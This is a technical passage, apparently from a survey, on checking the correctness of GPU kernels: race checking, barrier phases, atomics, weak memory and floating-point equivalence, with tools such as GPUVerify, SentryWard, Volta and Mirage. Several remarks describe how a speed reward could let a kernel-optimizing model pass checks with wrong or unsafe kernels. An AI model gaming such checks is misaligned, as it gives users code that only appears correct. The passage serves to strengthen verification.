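Because GPUVerify replaces the contents of shared memory with arbitrary values at every barrier, it cannot check what a kernel computes. If the last line of the `shift` kernel with its barrier were changed to `buf[t] = 0`, the kernel would erase the buffer instead of shifting it. GPUVerify would still verify it, since each thread writes only to its own cell. It would also accept the faulty block sum that stops one round early. A speed reward could use such a tool to reject kernels with races, but passing the check does not show that a kernel's output is right.

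Adding an assertion about the output doesn't solve this. Suppose the user asks GPUVerify to prove that the block sum returns in₀ + in₁ + … + in₂₅₅. After the first barrier, the shared array may contain anything, so the solver can fill it with zeros and report a wrong total. A proof would need to state what the array contains after each round. After the round with a given k, this is

s[j] = in[j] + in[j + k] + in[j + 2k] + … for every j below k,

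where the sum continues to the end of the block's 256 numbers. All the active threads together make this true, and a program with only two of them cannot establish it in general.

The same loss of information causes false alarms when one array supplies positions in another. If each thread executes `A[B[t]] = 1`, the kernel is race-free only if all the entries of B are different. Even if an earlier phase of the kernel made them different, GPUVerify loses that information at the barrier. The 2016 study excluded 40 kernels whose control flow depended on the contents of their input arrays. Users can describe the contents of shared memory at a barrier in a "barrier invariant", which they have to write by hand. The team also used GPUVerify as part of a separate method for prefix-sum kernels, which compute running totals.

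Race freedom does prove equivalence for one optimization, the removal of unnecessary barriers. Joshi and Muduganti's tool, GPURepair, removes these barriers from a kernel and adds missing ones, using GPUVerify to check each version. Suppose it removes a barrier from a kernel that uses no other synchronization, and the shorter kernel is still free of races and divergence. Every schedule of the original is also a possible schedule of the shorter kernel, because a barrier only restricts the order of steps. The shorter kernel gives the same result under all its schedules, so it must agree with the original, and GPUVerify doesn't need to compute that result.

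Most faster kernels change the calculation itself, for example by dividing the work differently between threads. To compare these kernels with a reference, a checker has to keep the values that every thread writes. Vu and Tan's checker and Volta, by Driscoll and colleagues, both do this for fixed configurations. Volta relies on its own proof that the schedule doesn't affect the result.

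## Asynchronous copies, atomics and weak memory

GPUVerify can check a kernel on a single schedule only if its threads synchronize solely at barriers. The fastest kernels for current GPUs don't meet this condition because they pass copies and matrix multiplications to separate hardware units, which carry out these operations while the thread that issued them continues.

### Warp specialization

In a barrier-only kernel, all threads of a block load some data, wait at a barrier, compute and wait again. This leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle during loading and the memory system mostly idle during computation. Warp specialization avoids this by giving the warps of a block different jobs. A producer warp loads the next piece of data while a consumer warp computes on the current one. Threads of the same warp lose time when they take different branches, but different warps can run different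 code without this slowdown.

*Verification of Producer-Consumer Synchronization in GPU Programs* (Sharma, Bauer and Aiken, 2015) reports that kernels whose warps signal each other through named barriers ran, in some cases, up to four times as fast as optimized conventional ones. Each processor on the GPU has 16 named barriers. A warp can wait at a barrier, or register its arrival and continue. This makes new errors possible. Two warps deadlock if each waits for a signal that the other would send only after its own wait. Long kernels also have to reuse the 16 barriers, and an arrival meant for a barrier's second use can count towards the first if it comes too soon.

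Sharma and colleagues built WEFT to check for these errors. They call a kernel well-synchronized if, under every schedule, it cannot deadlock and each arrival counts towards the intended use of its barrier. WEFT simulates the barrier instructions once and tests whether each use of a barrier must finish before any warp can arrive for the next. If so, the barriers impose the same order on every schedule, and WEFT can search for conflicting accesses that they leave unordered.

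WEFT checked each of 26 kernels in at most seven minutes and found harmful races in five. Three of the five kernels shared a bug that explained a two-year-old report of results that varied between runs. A compiler error caused the races in the other two, which, as far as the researchers knew, had never produced a wrong result despite extensive testing. WEFT covers only shared memory and does not check what a kernel computes.

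### A matrix multiplication with a missing wait

The main example in *SentryWard* is a more recent kind of kernel. One block of 128 threads multiplies a 128 by K matrix A by a K by 128 matrix B. It works on tiles, taking 64 columns of A and 64 rows of B at a time. A copying unit, the Tensor Memory Accelerator, brings the tiles into shared memory. The tensor cores, which are units for matrix arithmetic, multiply them and add the product to an array `acc` in a separate tensor memory. One thread is enough to start the work of each unit:

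```
thread 0, for each pair of tiles:
    wait for "empty"    (the tensor cores no longer need the old tiles)
    start copying both tiles; signal "full" when they have arrived

thread 32, for each pair of tiles:
    wait for "full"
    start the multiplication; signal "empty" when it has finished
    (after the last pair, signal "done" instead)

all 128 threads, at the end:
    wait for "done"
    copy one row of acc to the output
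```

The first wait for "empty" returns at once, because the buffers are not yet in use.

If the programmer leaves out the wait for "done", a thread can copy its row of `acc` before the tensor cores have written it, so the output depends on which happens first. Even thread 32, which started the multiplication, can read too early.

A test would probably expose the error in this small kernel, because the last two warps have no other work and reach `acc` almost immediately. In larger kernels, the usual timing can hide such errors. SentryWard found one in FlashMLA, a library of attention kernels, where threads could overwrite a shared buffer before other warps had finished reading it. The kernel passed all 1,534 of its tests, but delaying the reads made 637 of them give wrong outputs. Adding a barrier fixed the problem.

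### How a phase can complete too early

The three signals in this kernel are mbarriers, which are barriers in shared memory that both threads and hardware units can update. Each round of synchronization on an mbarrier is called a phase. Each mbarrier has one counter for the arrivals still expected and another for the data still in transit. The hardware counts this data in bytes, but the example uses matrix entries for simplicity.

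The "full" barrier expects one arrival, so its counters for pending arrivals and pending entries start at (1, 0). Thread 0 arrives and, in the same step, adds 16,384 pending entries for two tiles of 8,192 each. The counters are now (0, 16384), and each finished copy subtracts 8,192 from the second. When both counters reach zero, the phase completes, thread 32 can continue, and the counters return to (1, 0) for the next phase.

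Now suppose thread 0 announces each tile separately, just before it starts copying that tile. The outcome depends on how quickly the first copy finishes:

| Slow first copy | Counters | Fast first copy | Counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive, announce A | (0, 8192) | Arrive, announce A | (0, 8192) |
| Announce B | (0, 16384) | A arrives | (0, 0): phase completes |
| A arrives | (0, 8192) | Announce B | (1, 8192) |
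| B arrives | (0, 0): phase completes | B arrives | (1, 0) |

If the first copy is fast, the tensor cores may start before the tile of B has arrived and multiply whatever was in its buffer. A copy normally takes much longer than the next few instructions, so a test would rarely expose this error. WEFT's method cannot rule it out either, because it relies on counters that only go down.

### One graph for all schedules

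SentryWard checks PTX code with fixed tensor shapes and launch settings. It unrolls every loop, which leaves a finite list of instructions for each thread. It then splits each asynchronous instruction into separate events, such as the start of a copy, the copy itself and the update of the barrier.

Next, SentryWard simulates the kernel once. If the simulation gets stuck, the kernel can deadlock. Otherwise, SentryWard records the phase of every barrier update and every wait, and builds a graph with an arrow from one event to another wherever the first must come before the second. Some arrows follow the order of instructions within a thread, and others lead from the updates of a phase to the end of each wait for that phase.

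These arrows come from a single run, so SentryWard has to show that they hold in every run. It checks four conditions on the graph:

1. Each barrier is initialized before its first use.
2. All updates of one phase come before any update of the next.
3. Each wait can refer only to its intended phase. A wait usually identifies its phase only as odd or even, so it must not start too early or too late.
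4. No phase can complete before all its updates have happened.

For the fourth condition, SentryWard has to consider every set of updates that could have happened at some moment during the phase. If a set contains an update, it must also contain all the updates that the graph places before it. The counters must not reach zero for any such set except the full one. With separate announcements, the first announcement and the first finished copy form a set of this kind:

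(1, 0) + (−1, +8192) + (0, −8192) = (0, 0).

SentryWard therefore rejects this kernel. If thread 0 announces both tiles together, the second counter reaches zero only after both copies finish. SentryWard finds the smallest possible counter values with a minimum-cut algorithm, a standard graph method, so it doesn't have to list the sets, whose number can grow exponentially.

If the simulation succeeds, the kernel meets these conditions exactly when all schedules assign the same phases. The proof that the conditions are sufficient is by induction on the updates in an arbitrary schedule. Suppose every update so far has fallen into the same phase as in the simulation. The next update cannot fall into an earlier phase, because all of that phase's updates have already happened and completed it, or into a later phase, because its own phase cannot complete without it.

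The graph now describes every schedule, so SentryWard can use it to look for races. Two conflicting accesses race if no path of arrows connects them. The kernel without the wait for "done" meets all four conditions, but no path leads from the tensor cores' last write to the threads' reads, so SentryWard reports a race. It also checks that every access to tensor memory comes after the kernel allocates that memory and before the kernel releases it.

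When addresses depend on data, as in a gather operation, the user can state a property of the data, such as that all entries of an index table are different. An SMT solver then decides whether two accesses can overlap.

In a kernel without races, each read gets its value from the same write under every schedule. SentryWard can therefore execute the events symbolically in one order that fits the graph. For the matrix multiplication, it obtains

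C[t, j] = Σ A[t, 64i + k′] · B[64i + k′, j],

where i runs over the K/64 tiles and k′ from 0 to 63. The reference adds up A[t, k] · B[k, j] for k from 0 to K − 1. The terms match if k = 64i + k′, so SentryWard only has to show that the kernel uses each k exactly once. It does this with generating functions, which represent each index k by the power zᵏ. The kernel's indices give

(1 + z⁶⁴ + … + z^(K−64)) · (1 + z + … + z⁶³) = 1 + z + … + z^(K−1),

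which is also the generating function of the reference. If the kernel skipped a tile, 64 powers would be missing. This comparison doesn't require writing out the whole sum. For more complicated calculations, such as the running softmax in attention kernels, SentryWard relies on a fixed set of built-in invariants and cannot handle other patterns.

### Results on production kernels

SentryWard's evaluation covered 189 kernel configurations from 12 libraries and compilers, all for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Most were matrix multiplications or attention kernels, and 180 had a PyTorch reference for comparing outputs.

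| Outcome | Configurations |
|---|---|
| Verified | 105 |
| Flagged for a possible error | 64 |
| Unsupported, because of dynamic control flow | 17 |
| Not proved equivalent | 2 |
| Analysis budget exhausted | 1 |

A successful check took a median of 14.9 seconds. SentryWard uses a single template to represent threads that do the same work, so larger outputs add little time. For matrix multiplication, an output eight times as wide changed the time by less than 10%. Longer sums took more time, with matrix multiplication growing roughly in proportion to K.

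Of the 64 flagged configurations, 33 had a problem with the lifetime of a resource, such as releasing tensor memory too early. Another 18 had possible races, eight had barrier phases that depended on the schedule, and five had undefined behavior. SentryWard's reports led to fixes in the libraries CUTLASS, FlashMLA, FlashInfer and vLLM. SentryWard also found a race in a PyTorch 2.8 gradient kernel, where one thread stored a value while another might already be scaling it. PyTorch's developers had independently fixed the race in version 2.9 by adding a barrier. The two configurations that SentryWard could not prove equivalent also contained real errors, which its developers found by hand.

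*SentryWard* does not give the number of false alarms among the 64. It lists 15 selected findings, most of which the libraries' developers had confirmed or fixed. Some findings concern kernels that currently give correct results. In a CUTLASS attention kernel, for example, threads could signal that tensor memory was free before their reads from it had finished. The original kernel is correct only because the CUDA 13.2 compiler inserts the missing wait, which the program does not guarantee. The fix therefore does not change the generated code.

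A successful SentryWard check covers one configuration and treats floating-point numbers as exact reals. It also assumes that different pointer arguments never overlap, which the caller must ensure. SentryWard does not support general atomic operations and does not model delays before a write becomes visible to other threads.

### Atomic updates

Atomic updates of the same cell can happen in any order. Whether this affects the output depends on the operations and on what the threads do with the values they get back.

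To build a histogram, each thread reads a value v and atomically adds 1 to `count[v]`. The final counts are the same in any order, so a checker can use one schedule, provided no thread reads a count until all the updates have finished. Some other combinations of atomic operations give results that depend on the order. If one thread adds 1 to a cell holding 0 and another raises the cell to at least 5, the result is 5 when the addition comes first and 6 when it comes second. Floating-point sums can also differ in their last digits when the order changes.

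In the previous section's example, the old value that an atomic addition returns determines where each thread writes, so the output depends on the schedule. In other kernels, this value affects only which thread does which work. The following loop hands out tasks of unequal length, such as the pixels of a fractal image:

```
int i = atomicAdd(&next, 1);
while (i < n) {
    out[i] = compute(i);
    i = atomicAdd(&next, 1);
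}
```

A different thread may compute pixel 7 in each run, but the value of `out[7]` is always the same. An equivalence checker that follows each thread separately would detect different behavior under different schedules, even though the outputs match.

Bardsley and Donaldson, in *Warps and Atomics* (2014), extended GPUVerify's race check to atomic operations. They use GPUVerify's adversarial abstraction for every atomically updated array, because its arbitrary values cover all possible orders of the updates. This is enough for the histogram, because no address depends on the counts. In the loop above, it would let two threads receive the same i, causing a false alarm. They therefore added a rule that a counter that only increases never returns the same value twice. The rule fails if the counter overflows and wraps around, and they accept this small unsoundness.

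GPUVerify proved 15 of 22 kernels with atomic operations free of races after researchers fixed the bugs it found. One bug was in a benchmark's histogram kernel, where some threads could start counting before others had set the counts to zero. GPUVerify could not verify two of NVIDIA's fractal kernels because only thread 0 of each block fetches new work, and the two threads that GPUVerify models may not include thread 0.

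Bardsley and Donaldson also let GPUVerify assume that the 32 threads of a warp run in lockstep, which removed false alarms for seven kernels. This assumption is no longer safe, because the threads of a warp can progress independently on current GPUs. In kernels from vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, SentryWard found threads that could overwrite a shared value before other threads in the same warp had read it.

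### When writes become visible

The methods so far treat a write as visible to every thread as soon as it happens. No commercial processor guarantees this, because it would cost too much speed, as Tong, Gavrilenko and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Analysis of GPU Consistency*, point out. They give an example for ordinary x86 processors, in which x and y both start at 0:

| Thread 1 | Thread 2 |
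|---|---|
| x = 1 | y = 1 |
| read y | read x |

In any interleaving of the four steps, the last step is a read that follows both writes, so at least one thread should read 1. On a real processor, both can read 0, because each write first goes into a buffer on the core that made it, and the other core may read the old value from memory before the write gets there.

On a GPU, if one thread writes a result and then sets a flag to 1, another thread may see the flag set but still read the old result, because writes to different cells can become visible out of order. A barrier prevents this within a block by making all earlier writes visible, so weak memory does not affect race-free kernels that synchronize only with barriers.

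Threads in different blocks need a release write to set the flag and an acquire read to check it. If the read finds the flag set, everything the first thread wrote before setting it is also visible to the second thread. Both accesses have a scope, which can be the block, the GPU or the whole system. If the scope is only the block, accesses from different blocks don't synchronize, and the second thread can still read the old result. *GPUMC* calls this a heterogeneous race.

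Narrower scopes can be faster. Tong and colleagues cite a claim that removing excess synchronization speeds up several GPU applications by up to 55%, and call this a "tempting optimization". A speed reward would encourage a model to try the same optimization. SentryWard would not detect a scope that is too narrow, because it assumes that writes are visible immediately.

GPUMC, by contrast, explores every execution that a formal memory model allows, and visits each one once. Suppose one thread writes to two cells and another reads both, with no synchronization between them. Each read can return the old or the new value, so there are four executions. The number grows quickly with the number of threads. In one standard test, the published counts equal 2ⁿ − 1 for n threads, and GPUMC took 94 minutes to explore the roughly 4.2 million executions for 22 threads.

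GPUMC can stop much sooner if it finds an error. In a convolution program with 100 threads, it found a heterogeneous race in 48 seconds. It can also repair such races by widening the scopes. With only four threads, it had to explore all 995,328 executions to confirm that the repaired convolution had no other errors, which took somewhere between ten minutes and six hours. GPUMC unrolls loops only up to a limit the user chooses.

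Dartagnan, the tool used by Tong and colleagues, also unrolls loops up to a limit. It then encodes the program, the memory model and the negation of the desired property as one formula for an SMT solver. It supports memory models for PTX and for Vulkan, a programming interface for GPUs from several manufacturers, and can check final values, data races and termination.

Earlier tools for these models ran out of memory at about 20 instructions for Vulkan and 60 for PTX. Tong and colleagues demonstrate Dartagnan on a hand-written barrier that uses flags in global memory to let blocks wait for each other. With nine threads, this program has 457 instructions.

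In a comparison by GPUMC's developers, GPUMC verified a lock with eight threads in 50 seconds, while Dartagnan took 1,300. Dartagnan also missed races in two faulty 24-thread versions of the handmade barrier when it unrolled loops 12 times, and it ran out of memory when it unrolled them 13 times. The two tools use different memory models, so the comparison is approximate. The matrix multiplication above uses 128 threads in a single block, far more than either tool checked exhaustively in these experiments.

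The memory models can contain errors too. Tong and colleagues found, while testing Dartagnan, that Vulkan's official model allowed another thread's write to come between the read and the write of an atomic update. A checker based on this model could have reported errors that a correct GPU would never produce. The Vulkan standard's maintainers accepted a correction.

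## What agreement means in floating point

GPUs do most of their arithmetic in floating point, which stores a number as a fixed count of binary digits and an exponent that sets its scale. A 32-bit float has 24 significant binary digits. Around 10⁸, that is enough to represent only every eighth whole number, and the processor rounds any other result to the nearest one. This leads to

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1.

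The first calculation rounds 10⁸ + 1 back to 10⁸ and loses the 1.

Parallel programs routinely reorder additions, which can change a floating-point sum. Suppose the block sum from the first section receives in₀ = 10⁸, in₁ = 1, in₁₂₈ = −10⁸ and zeros everywhere else. A plain loop adds from left to right, loses the 1 to rounding and returns 0. The kernel's first round adds in₁₂₈ to in₀, which cancels exactly, so the kernel returns the correct total of 1. If in₁ and in₁₂₈ are swapped, the loop returns 1 and the kernel returns 0. A kernel that uses atomic additions may return different bits for the same input, because the order of those additions can vary between runs.

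### Three notions of agreement

In the strictest sense, two programs agree if they return identical bits. Differential tests only require the outputs to lie within a tolerance of each other. A checker can also ignore rounding. It then replaces each floating-point operation with the exact operation on real numbers and determines whether the two programs compute the same function.

| Change to the program | Identical bits | Within a tolerance | Equal over the reals |
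|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same numbers in another order | Usually rejects | Usually accepts | Accepts |
| Add a small constant instead of subtracting it | Rejects | Often accepts | Rejects |
| Leave out a step that prevents overflow | Rejects | Accepts if the test inputs are small | Accepts |
| Round intermediate results to 16 bits | Usually rejects | Depends on the tolerance | Accepts |
| Replace a function with a close approximation | Rejects | Usually accepts | Rejects |

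Equality over the reals rejects small errors that a tolerance allows, but it also accepts numerical failures that a test might catch, so neither criterion is stricter than the other.

Closeness also does not carry over from one comparison to the next. With a tolerance of 0.01, the output 1.009 agrees with 1.000, and 1.018 agrees with 1.009, but 1.018 does not agree with 1.000. An optimizer that compares each version only with the previous one can therefore drift away from the original. This cannot happen with the other two notions.

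### What identical bits would cost

If the candidate performs the same operations in the same order, a checker can prove with little computation that the results are bit-identical by treating each floating-point operation as an uninterpreted function, as GPUVerify does. This is enough for rewrites that only move data, such as keeping a tile in shared memory. But Driscoll and colleagues point out that standard GPU optimizations are invalid in this model, because it does not let the checker reorder a sum.

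Even a routine choice by the compiler can change the bits of a result. GPUs have a fused multiply-add instruction, which computes a·b + c and rounds only once. Separate multiply and add instructions also round the product. With a = b = 1 + 2⁻¹² and c = −(1 + 2⁻¹¹), the exact answer is 2⁻²⁴, and the fused instruction returns it. The separate instructions return 0 because the multiplication rounds a·b to 1 + 2⁻¹¹.

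A solver can also model the rounding itself, bit by bit. To multiply two 32-bit floats, the circuit multiplies two 24-bit numbers, which takes 24 × 24 = 576 partial products. One output of a matrix multiplication with K = 4,096 needs 4,096 such multiplications, or about 2.4 million partial products for each program. Every addition needs further circuits to align the two numbers, add them, shift the result back and round it. Integer circuits are simpler, yet Alive2 could not finish the earlier example with 32-bit integer division in two hours.

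A faster solver would not make the verdicts more useful. A solver can correctly report a reordered sum as "inequivalent" after finding a single input, such as 10⁸, 1 and −10⁸, for which the results differ. Driscoll and colleagues expect a sound floating-point checker to reject many aggressively optimized kernels, since such kernels almost never match their references bit for bit.

### Why kernel checkers use real numbers

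Volta, Racer (Vu and Tan's checker), Dirigo and SentryWard all treat floating-point numbers as exact reals. Driscoll and colleagues justify this for Volta by noting that kernel programmers and specialized compilers already rearrange tensor calculations as if the numbers were real, much as gcc does with `-ffast-math`. They acknowledge that such changes are unsound for floating-point arithmetic. Volta therefore checks whether an optimization is correct by the standard its programmer used.

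Biberstein and colleagues call the same choice in Dirigo both desirable and undesirable. It allows optimized kernels whose results differ from the reference in their last bits, but it prevents Dirigo from checking numerical stability, which is how well a calculation limits the growth of rounding errors. They consider floating-point support an open problem, partly because a single tolerance cannot separate acceptable approximations from numerical errors.

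Vu and Tan present exact arithmetic mainly as an advantage, since any difference that remains must be a difference between the functions. This is true under their model and makes an inequivalent verdict more informative, but an equivalent verdict still does not show how accurately the candidate computes the function.

Treating values as real numbers also lets Racer use ordinary algebra. It passes the difference between two output formulas to SymPy, a computer algebra system, to check whether the difference simplifies to zero. If one program returns (x + y)² and the other x² + 2xy + y², SymPy can show that they are equal by multiplying out the square. Atomic additions are also easier to handle, because real addition gives the same total in any order. Racer can therefore collect all the atomic additions to a cell and combine them at the next barrier or at the end of the launch.

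### A wrong formula within the tolerance

The normalization bug from the first section is in InstanceNorm, a kernel in the FlagGems library. InstanceNorm subtracts the mean from a group of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. To avoid dividing by zero, it first adds a small constant ε to the variance v, and it stores

r = 1/√(v + ε).

The kernel later computes v from 1/r², which equals v + ε, but adds ε instead of subtracting it, so the result is v + 2ε.

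PyTorch's default for ε is 10⁻⁵. If the true variance is 1, the kernel computes 1.00002. KernelBench's current test for 32-bit numbers would allow an error of about 0.0002, ten times the actual error. The bug is more serious when the variance is small. For v = 10⁻⁶, the kernel computes 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 21 times the correct value, but the error is still 0.00002, so it passes the test.

The kernel uses this variance to update a running average, which a model can later use for normalization. If the average settles at 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶, the model divides by about 0.0056 instead of 0.0033, and its normalized values are 40% too small.

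Checking equality over the reals catches the bug, because 2ε is not zero, however small ε is. Vu and Tan found six bugs of this kind, in which the error stayed below the tolerance. They warn that such errors can compound over millions of training steps and make training fail, but they don't demonstrate this. In an ordinary weighted average, the error from this bug would level off at 2ε, so the harm depends mainly on how small the variances are.

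If the difference does not simplify to a constant, Racer substitutes fractions for the inputs and evaluates both formulas exactly. Square roots and exponentials rarely have exact fractional values, so for these it calculates an interval that must contain the true difference. It reports a bug only if the interval excludes zero, so rounding inside the checker cannot cause a false alarm.

Dirigo must reproduce a difference on the actual programs before reporting it, so it uses the solver to find an input that makes the difference large. Biberstein and colleagues confirmed 226 wrong calculations this way, with differences well above the tolerance. In another 221 cases, the solver found a difference over the reals that Dirigo could not reproduce convincingly. Some of these may be real bugs, and others may come from the simplified model. For the InstanceNorm bug, no input can make the error in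 the recovered variance larger than 2ε, so a difference in that output would not meet Dirigo's standard for reporting.

### Equal formulas that fail on a GPU

The first example in Driscoll and colleagues' paper is softmax. For the inputs x₁, …, xₙ, its outputs are

yᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)).

FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, first subtracts the largest input M from every xᵢ. Over the reals, this doesn't change the result, because exp(xᵢ − M) = exp(xᵢ)/exp(M) and the factor exp(M) cancels. Volta proves the two versions equivalent.

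The largest 32-bit float is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. exp(88) is about 1.7 × 10³⁸ and still fits, while exp(89) is about 4.5 × 10³⁸ and becomes infinity. For the inputs 89 and 88, the two versions give:

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| With the maximum subtracted | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Without | ∞/∞, not a number | 0 |

The sum can also overflow when no single term does. For three inputs of 88, the exponentials add up to about 5 × 10³⁸, which overflows a 32-bit float. The simple version then divides each term by infinity and returns three zeros, where the correct answer is one third each. If all the inputs are −110, it computes 0/0, because exp(−110) is too small for a 32-bit float and rounds to zero. In 16-bit floats, whose largest value is 65,504, even exp(12) overflows.

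Driscoll and colleagues use the simple version as the reference and the stable one as the candidate. Equality is symmetric, so Volta would also accept a candidate that removes the subtraction from a stable reference. That candidate does less computation because it doesn't need to find the maximum. It would also tend to pass KernelBench's default test, since inputs from a standard normal distribution almost never exceed 6. A speed reward that required both the proof and the test would still favor removing the safeguard.

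Rounding, like overflow, can make formulas that are equal over the reals give different results. A kernel can calculate a variance in a single pass over the data as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This is faster than finding the mean first and then averaging the squared distances from it, and gives the same result over the reals. For the inputs 10,000 and 10,001, the variance is 0.25. In 32-bit arithmetic, the mean of the squares and the square of the mean both come out as 100,010,000, so the single-pass formula gives 0. With ε = 10⁻⁵, a normalization kernel would then divide by about 0.003 instead of 0.5 and return −158 and 158 instead of −1 and 1.

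Separate tools can bound a program's rounding error, which would complement a proof over the reals. Driscoll and colleagues find these bounds of little use for reordered tensor calculations, because contrived inputs make the worst-case error huge. The bounds are more useful if the user limits the inputs. For example, the simple softmax cannot overflow on 4,096 numbers if none exceeds 80.

### Approximations and functions made of bit operations

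Requiring exact equality causes a different problem for functions such as logarithms, which a processor can only approximate. NVIDIA's compiler may translate `log(x)` into many instructions that copy the bits of x into an integer register, separate the exponent from the digits and evaluate a polynomial. Copying bits has no meaning if x is treated as a real number, and the polynomial is not exactly equal to the logarithm.

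Vu and Tan therefore gave Racer templates for common routines. When a routine's coefficients, operations and conditions all match a template, Racer replaces the whole routine with the exact mathematical function. Dirigo does the same with eleven patterns, which cover every such function in its main dataset. The comparison then ignores the library routine's approximation error. Volta has a related restriction on memory and generally requires a kernel to read a value at the width it was last stored, because half of a real number has no clear meaning.

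Programmers also introduce approximations. The activation function GELU has an exact form and a popular approximation that uses tanh. At x = 2.7, the exact form gives about 2.6906 and the approximation about 2.6911. A check for strict equality over the reals would reject replacing the exact form with the approximation, so Biberstein and colleagues let the user declare the two equivalent. They used this setting in their evaluation, and another that accepts the compiler's faster, less accurate versions of standard functions.

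The permitted difference in GELU is more than twenty times the error in the InstanceNorm variance with the default ε. Under these rules, a change is acceptable because a person has approved the replacement, regardless of the size of the numerical difference. This lets a checker allow a known approximation without allowing every bug of the same size.

### Silent changes of precision

Kernels often convert numbers between 32-bit and 16-bit formats. Storing numbers in 16 bits halves the memory traffic, and tensor cores process 16-bit numbers especially fast. A candidate can therefore run faster by converting its inputs to 16 bits, calculating with those and converting the result back.

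Driscoll and colleagues model conversions between floating-point widths as the identity, so a conversion doesn't change the number in Volta's formula. Suppose the reference adds 4,096 numbers in 32-bit arithmetic and the candidate keeps its running total in 16 bits. Both give the formula x₁ + x₂ + … + x₄₀₉₆, so the difference in precision doesn't cause Volta to reject the candidate.

If all the inputs are 1, the reference returns 4,096. The candidate's running total is correct up to 2,048. A standard 16-bit float has 11 significant binary digits, so beyond that point it can represent only even numbers. The next sum, 2,049, lies halfway between two of them, and the usual rule rounds it back to 2,048. The same happens at every later addition, so the candidate returns 2,048, half the correct total. It would have returned 4,096 if it had added the ones in pairs, then added those sums in pairs,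 and so on, because every partial sum would then be a power of two.

The other checkers have the same blind spot, although their papers describe it in different terms:

- Racer turns every floating-point instruction into an operation on real numbers. Vu and Tan show a kernel that adds two 32-bit numbers and stores the sum in 16 bits, but they give no separate rule for the conversion. Since no rounding takes place in their model, the conversion presumably leaves the formula unchanged.
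- Biberstein and colleagues state that Dirigo cannot find bugs caused by insufficient precision.
- *SentryWard* excludes all rounding effects, although its test set includes 16-bit kernels and some for quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory.

This assumption can leave out much of what a quantization kernel does. The kernel might divide each number x by a scale factor s and store the result as an 8-bit float. Under Volta's rule, the formula is x/s, so a proof would cover the scaling but not the rounding.

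A checker could instead write each conversion to 16 bits as a function round₁₆(x) and assume nothing more about it. The candidate's formula would then contain roundings that the reference's doesn't, and the proof would fail. But the checker would also reject many good kernels. A reference made of several 16-bit operations rounds after each one, while a kernel that merges them can keep the intermediate results in 32 bits and round only once, which is usually more accurate.

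Differential tests are useful here because they run the real conversions. Between 1 and 2, neighboring 16-bit floats are 1/1024 apart, so rounding can change a number by up to about 0.0005. KernelBench's current 32-bit tolerance allows an error of about 0.0002 for values near 1, so the test would catch a candidate that copied its input through a 16-bit format. The same candidate would pass with the tolerance of 10⁻² that Biberstein and colleagues report. PTX instructions specify their number formats, so a simple scan could list every conversion to a narrower format for approval by a person or a fixed rule.

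### Mirage's tests in a finite field

Random testing can also target equality over the reals. Mirage (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a superoptimizer for tensor programs, evaluates a candidate program and the original on random inputs from finite fields instead of proving that they match.

The simplest finite field consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime. After each operation, the program keeps only the remainder on division by p. Addition and multiplication work as usual, and division by any nonzero number is exact. Nothing is rounded, so the test doesn't need a tolerance.

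Suppose p = 101 and a faulty candidate returns x² + y² instead of (x + y)². The outputs differ by 2xy, which is zero only if x or y is zero. That is true for 201 of the 10,201 possible pairs, so one random test misses the error about 2% of the time. The probability that ten independent tests all miss it is about 10⁻¹⁷. In general, if the difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree d over the field, a random test misses it with probability at most d/p.

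The exponential function needs a substitute. A power ωˣ of a fixed number ω works, because ωˣ⁺ʸ = ωˣ · ωʸ. With p = 7 and ω = 2, the powers repeat after three steps, since 2³ = 8 leaves a remainder of 1, so the exponents only matter modulo 3. For the inputs 1 and 2, the first output of the simple softmax is

2¹ / (2¹ + 2²) = 2/6 = 5,

because 5 · 6 = 30 leaves a remainder of 2. Subtracting 2 from both inputs turns the exponents into −1 and 0. Modulo 3, −1 is the same as 2, so the result is

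2² / (2² + 2⁰) = 4/5 = 5.

The shift cancels in the finite field just as it does over the reals.

Formulas that are equal by these rules always pass, but a pair that passes is only probably equal. The choice of p matters. For example, 1 and 102 are equal modulo 101, so a candidate that multiplied by 102 instead of 1 would pass every test with the prime p = 101.

Vu and Tan describe Mirage's check as probabilistic, with formal guarantees for its program representation. The guarantees therefore don't cover errors that a compiler later introduces in the PTX code, which is the code Racer and Volta examine directly. According to Driscoll and colleagues, Mirage's representation consists of multilinear operations such as matrix multiplication, plus division and exponentiation. It doesn't include a maximum, which would be hard to add because the numbers in a finite field have no order that fits their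 arithmetic. Like the other checkers, Mirage compares exact formulas, so a program that passes can still overflow or lose precision.

Driscoll and colleagues also argue that the procedure is not provably sound. It rests on a result by Li and Wu that applies only if the coefficients are algebraic numbers, the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. These include √2 but not e or π. The restriction may matter little in practice, because every floating-point constant in a program is a fraction and therefore algebraic. For Volta, Driscoll and colleagues proved a theorem that allows any real coefficients, so Volta needs no random tests to decide equality for a class of formulas with exponentials.

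## The fixed-shape kernels that Volta can decide

No checker can decide equivalence for every pair of kernels, so Volta accepts only kernels whose only unknowns are the numbers inside the tensors. In such a kernel, every loop runs a known number of times and every address is a constant, so each output is a finite formula that Volta can compare with the other kernel's formula. Driscoll and colleagues published a first version of this work in November 2025 and presented it at OOPSLA, a programming languages conference, on 6 October 2026. They describe Volta ("Verification Of Large Thread Arrays") as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels.

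### Structured CTAs

Driscoll and colleagues use the term "structured CTA" for a kernel that Volta accepts. CTA stands for cooperative thread array, NVIDIA's other name for a thread block. The user gives Volta the PTX code of both kernels, the launch settings, and the location and size of each tensor. A kernel is a structured CTA if this information determines which way each thread goes at every branch and which address it uses for every load or store.

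Each thread's program then becomes a list of simple steps. A step can set a register to a constant, copy a register, combine two registers, read or write a memory cell, or wait at a barrier for a given set of threads. The list contains no loops or branches, because Volta follows them during symbolic execution and records only the resulting steps.

Volta can resolve the condition `if (t < k)` in the block sum because both numbers are known. It can also handle causal attention, in which each token ignores later tokens, because the mask depends only on positions. Volta stops with an error at a branch on `x[t] > 0`, because the result depends on the unknown value of a tensor entry. It can handle the maximum of `x[t]` and 0, because the maximum can stay in the formula as a single operation.

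Driscoll and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that real kernels fit this class:

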